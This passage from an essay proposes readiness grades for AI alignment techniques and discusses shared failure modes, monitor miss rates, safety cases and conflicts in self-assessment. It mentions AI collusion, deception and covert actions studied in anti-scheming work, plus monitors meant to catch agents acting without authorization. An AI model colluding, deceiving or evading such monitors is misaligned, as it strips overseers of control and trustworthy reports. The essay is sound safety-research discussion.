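Training on AI feedback was vulnerable to the same five conditions, and so was weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Both were also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. Even if a developer used all three techniques together, any one of the five conditions could make them all fail.

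Other combinations looked better. One paired debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity. The only condition that clearly threatened both techniques was a model learning the wrong lesson from alignment training.

Dung and Mai based these judgments on reasoning rather than experiments, and call them exploratory. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, a technique that builds up a model's abilities by having a person divide hard tasks into easier ones. In their table, they classify it as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Still, the three techniques that share the most weaknesses all rely on the same basic training process, so their failures are unlikely to be independent.

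This is a problem for a rule that favors high grades. The three similar techniques are cheap and fit easily into existing training, so developers use and test them more, and their grades rise. Debate and other unusual methods remain at low levels because few people have tried them on leading models. A developer who chose the three highest-graded techniques could easily end up with three that fail together. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques with different weaknesses, even if each is less reliable by itself.

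Assessors could reduce the problem by grading combinations as well as single techniques. For two monitors, they would test the second on the cases the first missed and report the combined miss rate. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun estimating the risk that remains when several safeguards work together. They are also exploring written arguments, modeled on the "safety cases" used in other industries, in which a developer explains why a system is safe and gives evidence for each step. The developer could use a safety case to explain why two defenses would be expected to fail in different circumstances. A readiness grade could be evidence in that argument but couldn't replace it.

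### Who would assign the grades?

AI developers would probably grade their own techniques, at least at first, because they have the models, test results and staff. They would also benefit from high grades. They already set and judge some of their own safety goals. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to match or exceed the combined results of everyone in the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early.

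That goal concerns misuse rather than alignment, and it was better designed than many self-assessments. Anthropic published the target beforehand and compared its system with the work of outsiders, so it couldn't quietly choose an easier test afterwards. But Anthropic set the target, ran the comparison and declared success itself. A weapon program's manager has a similar conflict of interest but must at least convince a milestone decision authority who can refuse approval.

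Independent evaluators could do some of the grading. In the anti-scheming project, OpenAI led most of the training, while Apollo Research led the evaluations and had limited access to the models' hidden reasoning. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside a developer to test specific claims, for example that the developer's monitors cover every internal use of its AI agents, or that they would detect an agent operating without authorization. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

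Such claims are easier to test than a general claim that a technique is "mature", and evaluators inside the company could check whether its list of uses is complete. They could make a grade more accurate, but they would still depend on the developer for access and couldn't use the grade to stop a release unless the developer or a government gave them that power.

### Low grades for theory

Theoretical work would always receive a low grade. Even an important theorem about how AI systems learn would be at TRL 1 on NASA's scale. Dung and Mai cite a proof that honest strategies can win debates under certain assumptions, but they know of no demonstration of debate built into a highly capable general-purpose model.

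On Martin's scale, theory becomes essential at level 8, where misalignment appears too suddenly for experiments to help. If alignment is that hard, the techniques with the highest readiness grades would fail, and only the research with the lowest grades would be worth doing. A funder who treated TRLs as a measure of merit would then fund the wrong projects.

A low grade means that developers shouldn't depend on a technique yet, but it doesn't justify ending research on it. As with an off-ramp in a defense program, an AI developer could refuse to base a release on debate while a public funder paid for ten more years of research on it. This distinction would need protection in practice, because people who have to cut budgets might mistake a low grade for a sign that a project is doing badly.

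Theory could also help other techniques earn higher grades by supplying the predictions that NASA's criteria require. OpenAI had no theory for why its training reduced covert actions much more than it reduced deception in realistic conversations. A theory that predicted both results in advance would still be at a low readiness level itself, but it would give assessors a much better reason to trust the training.
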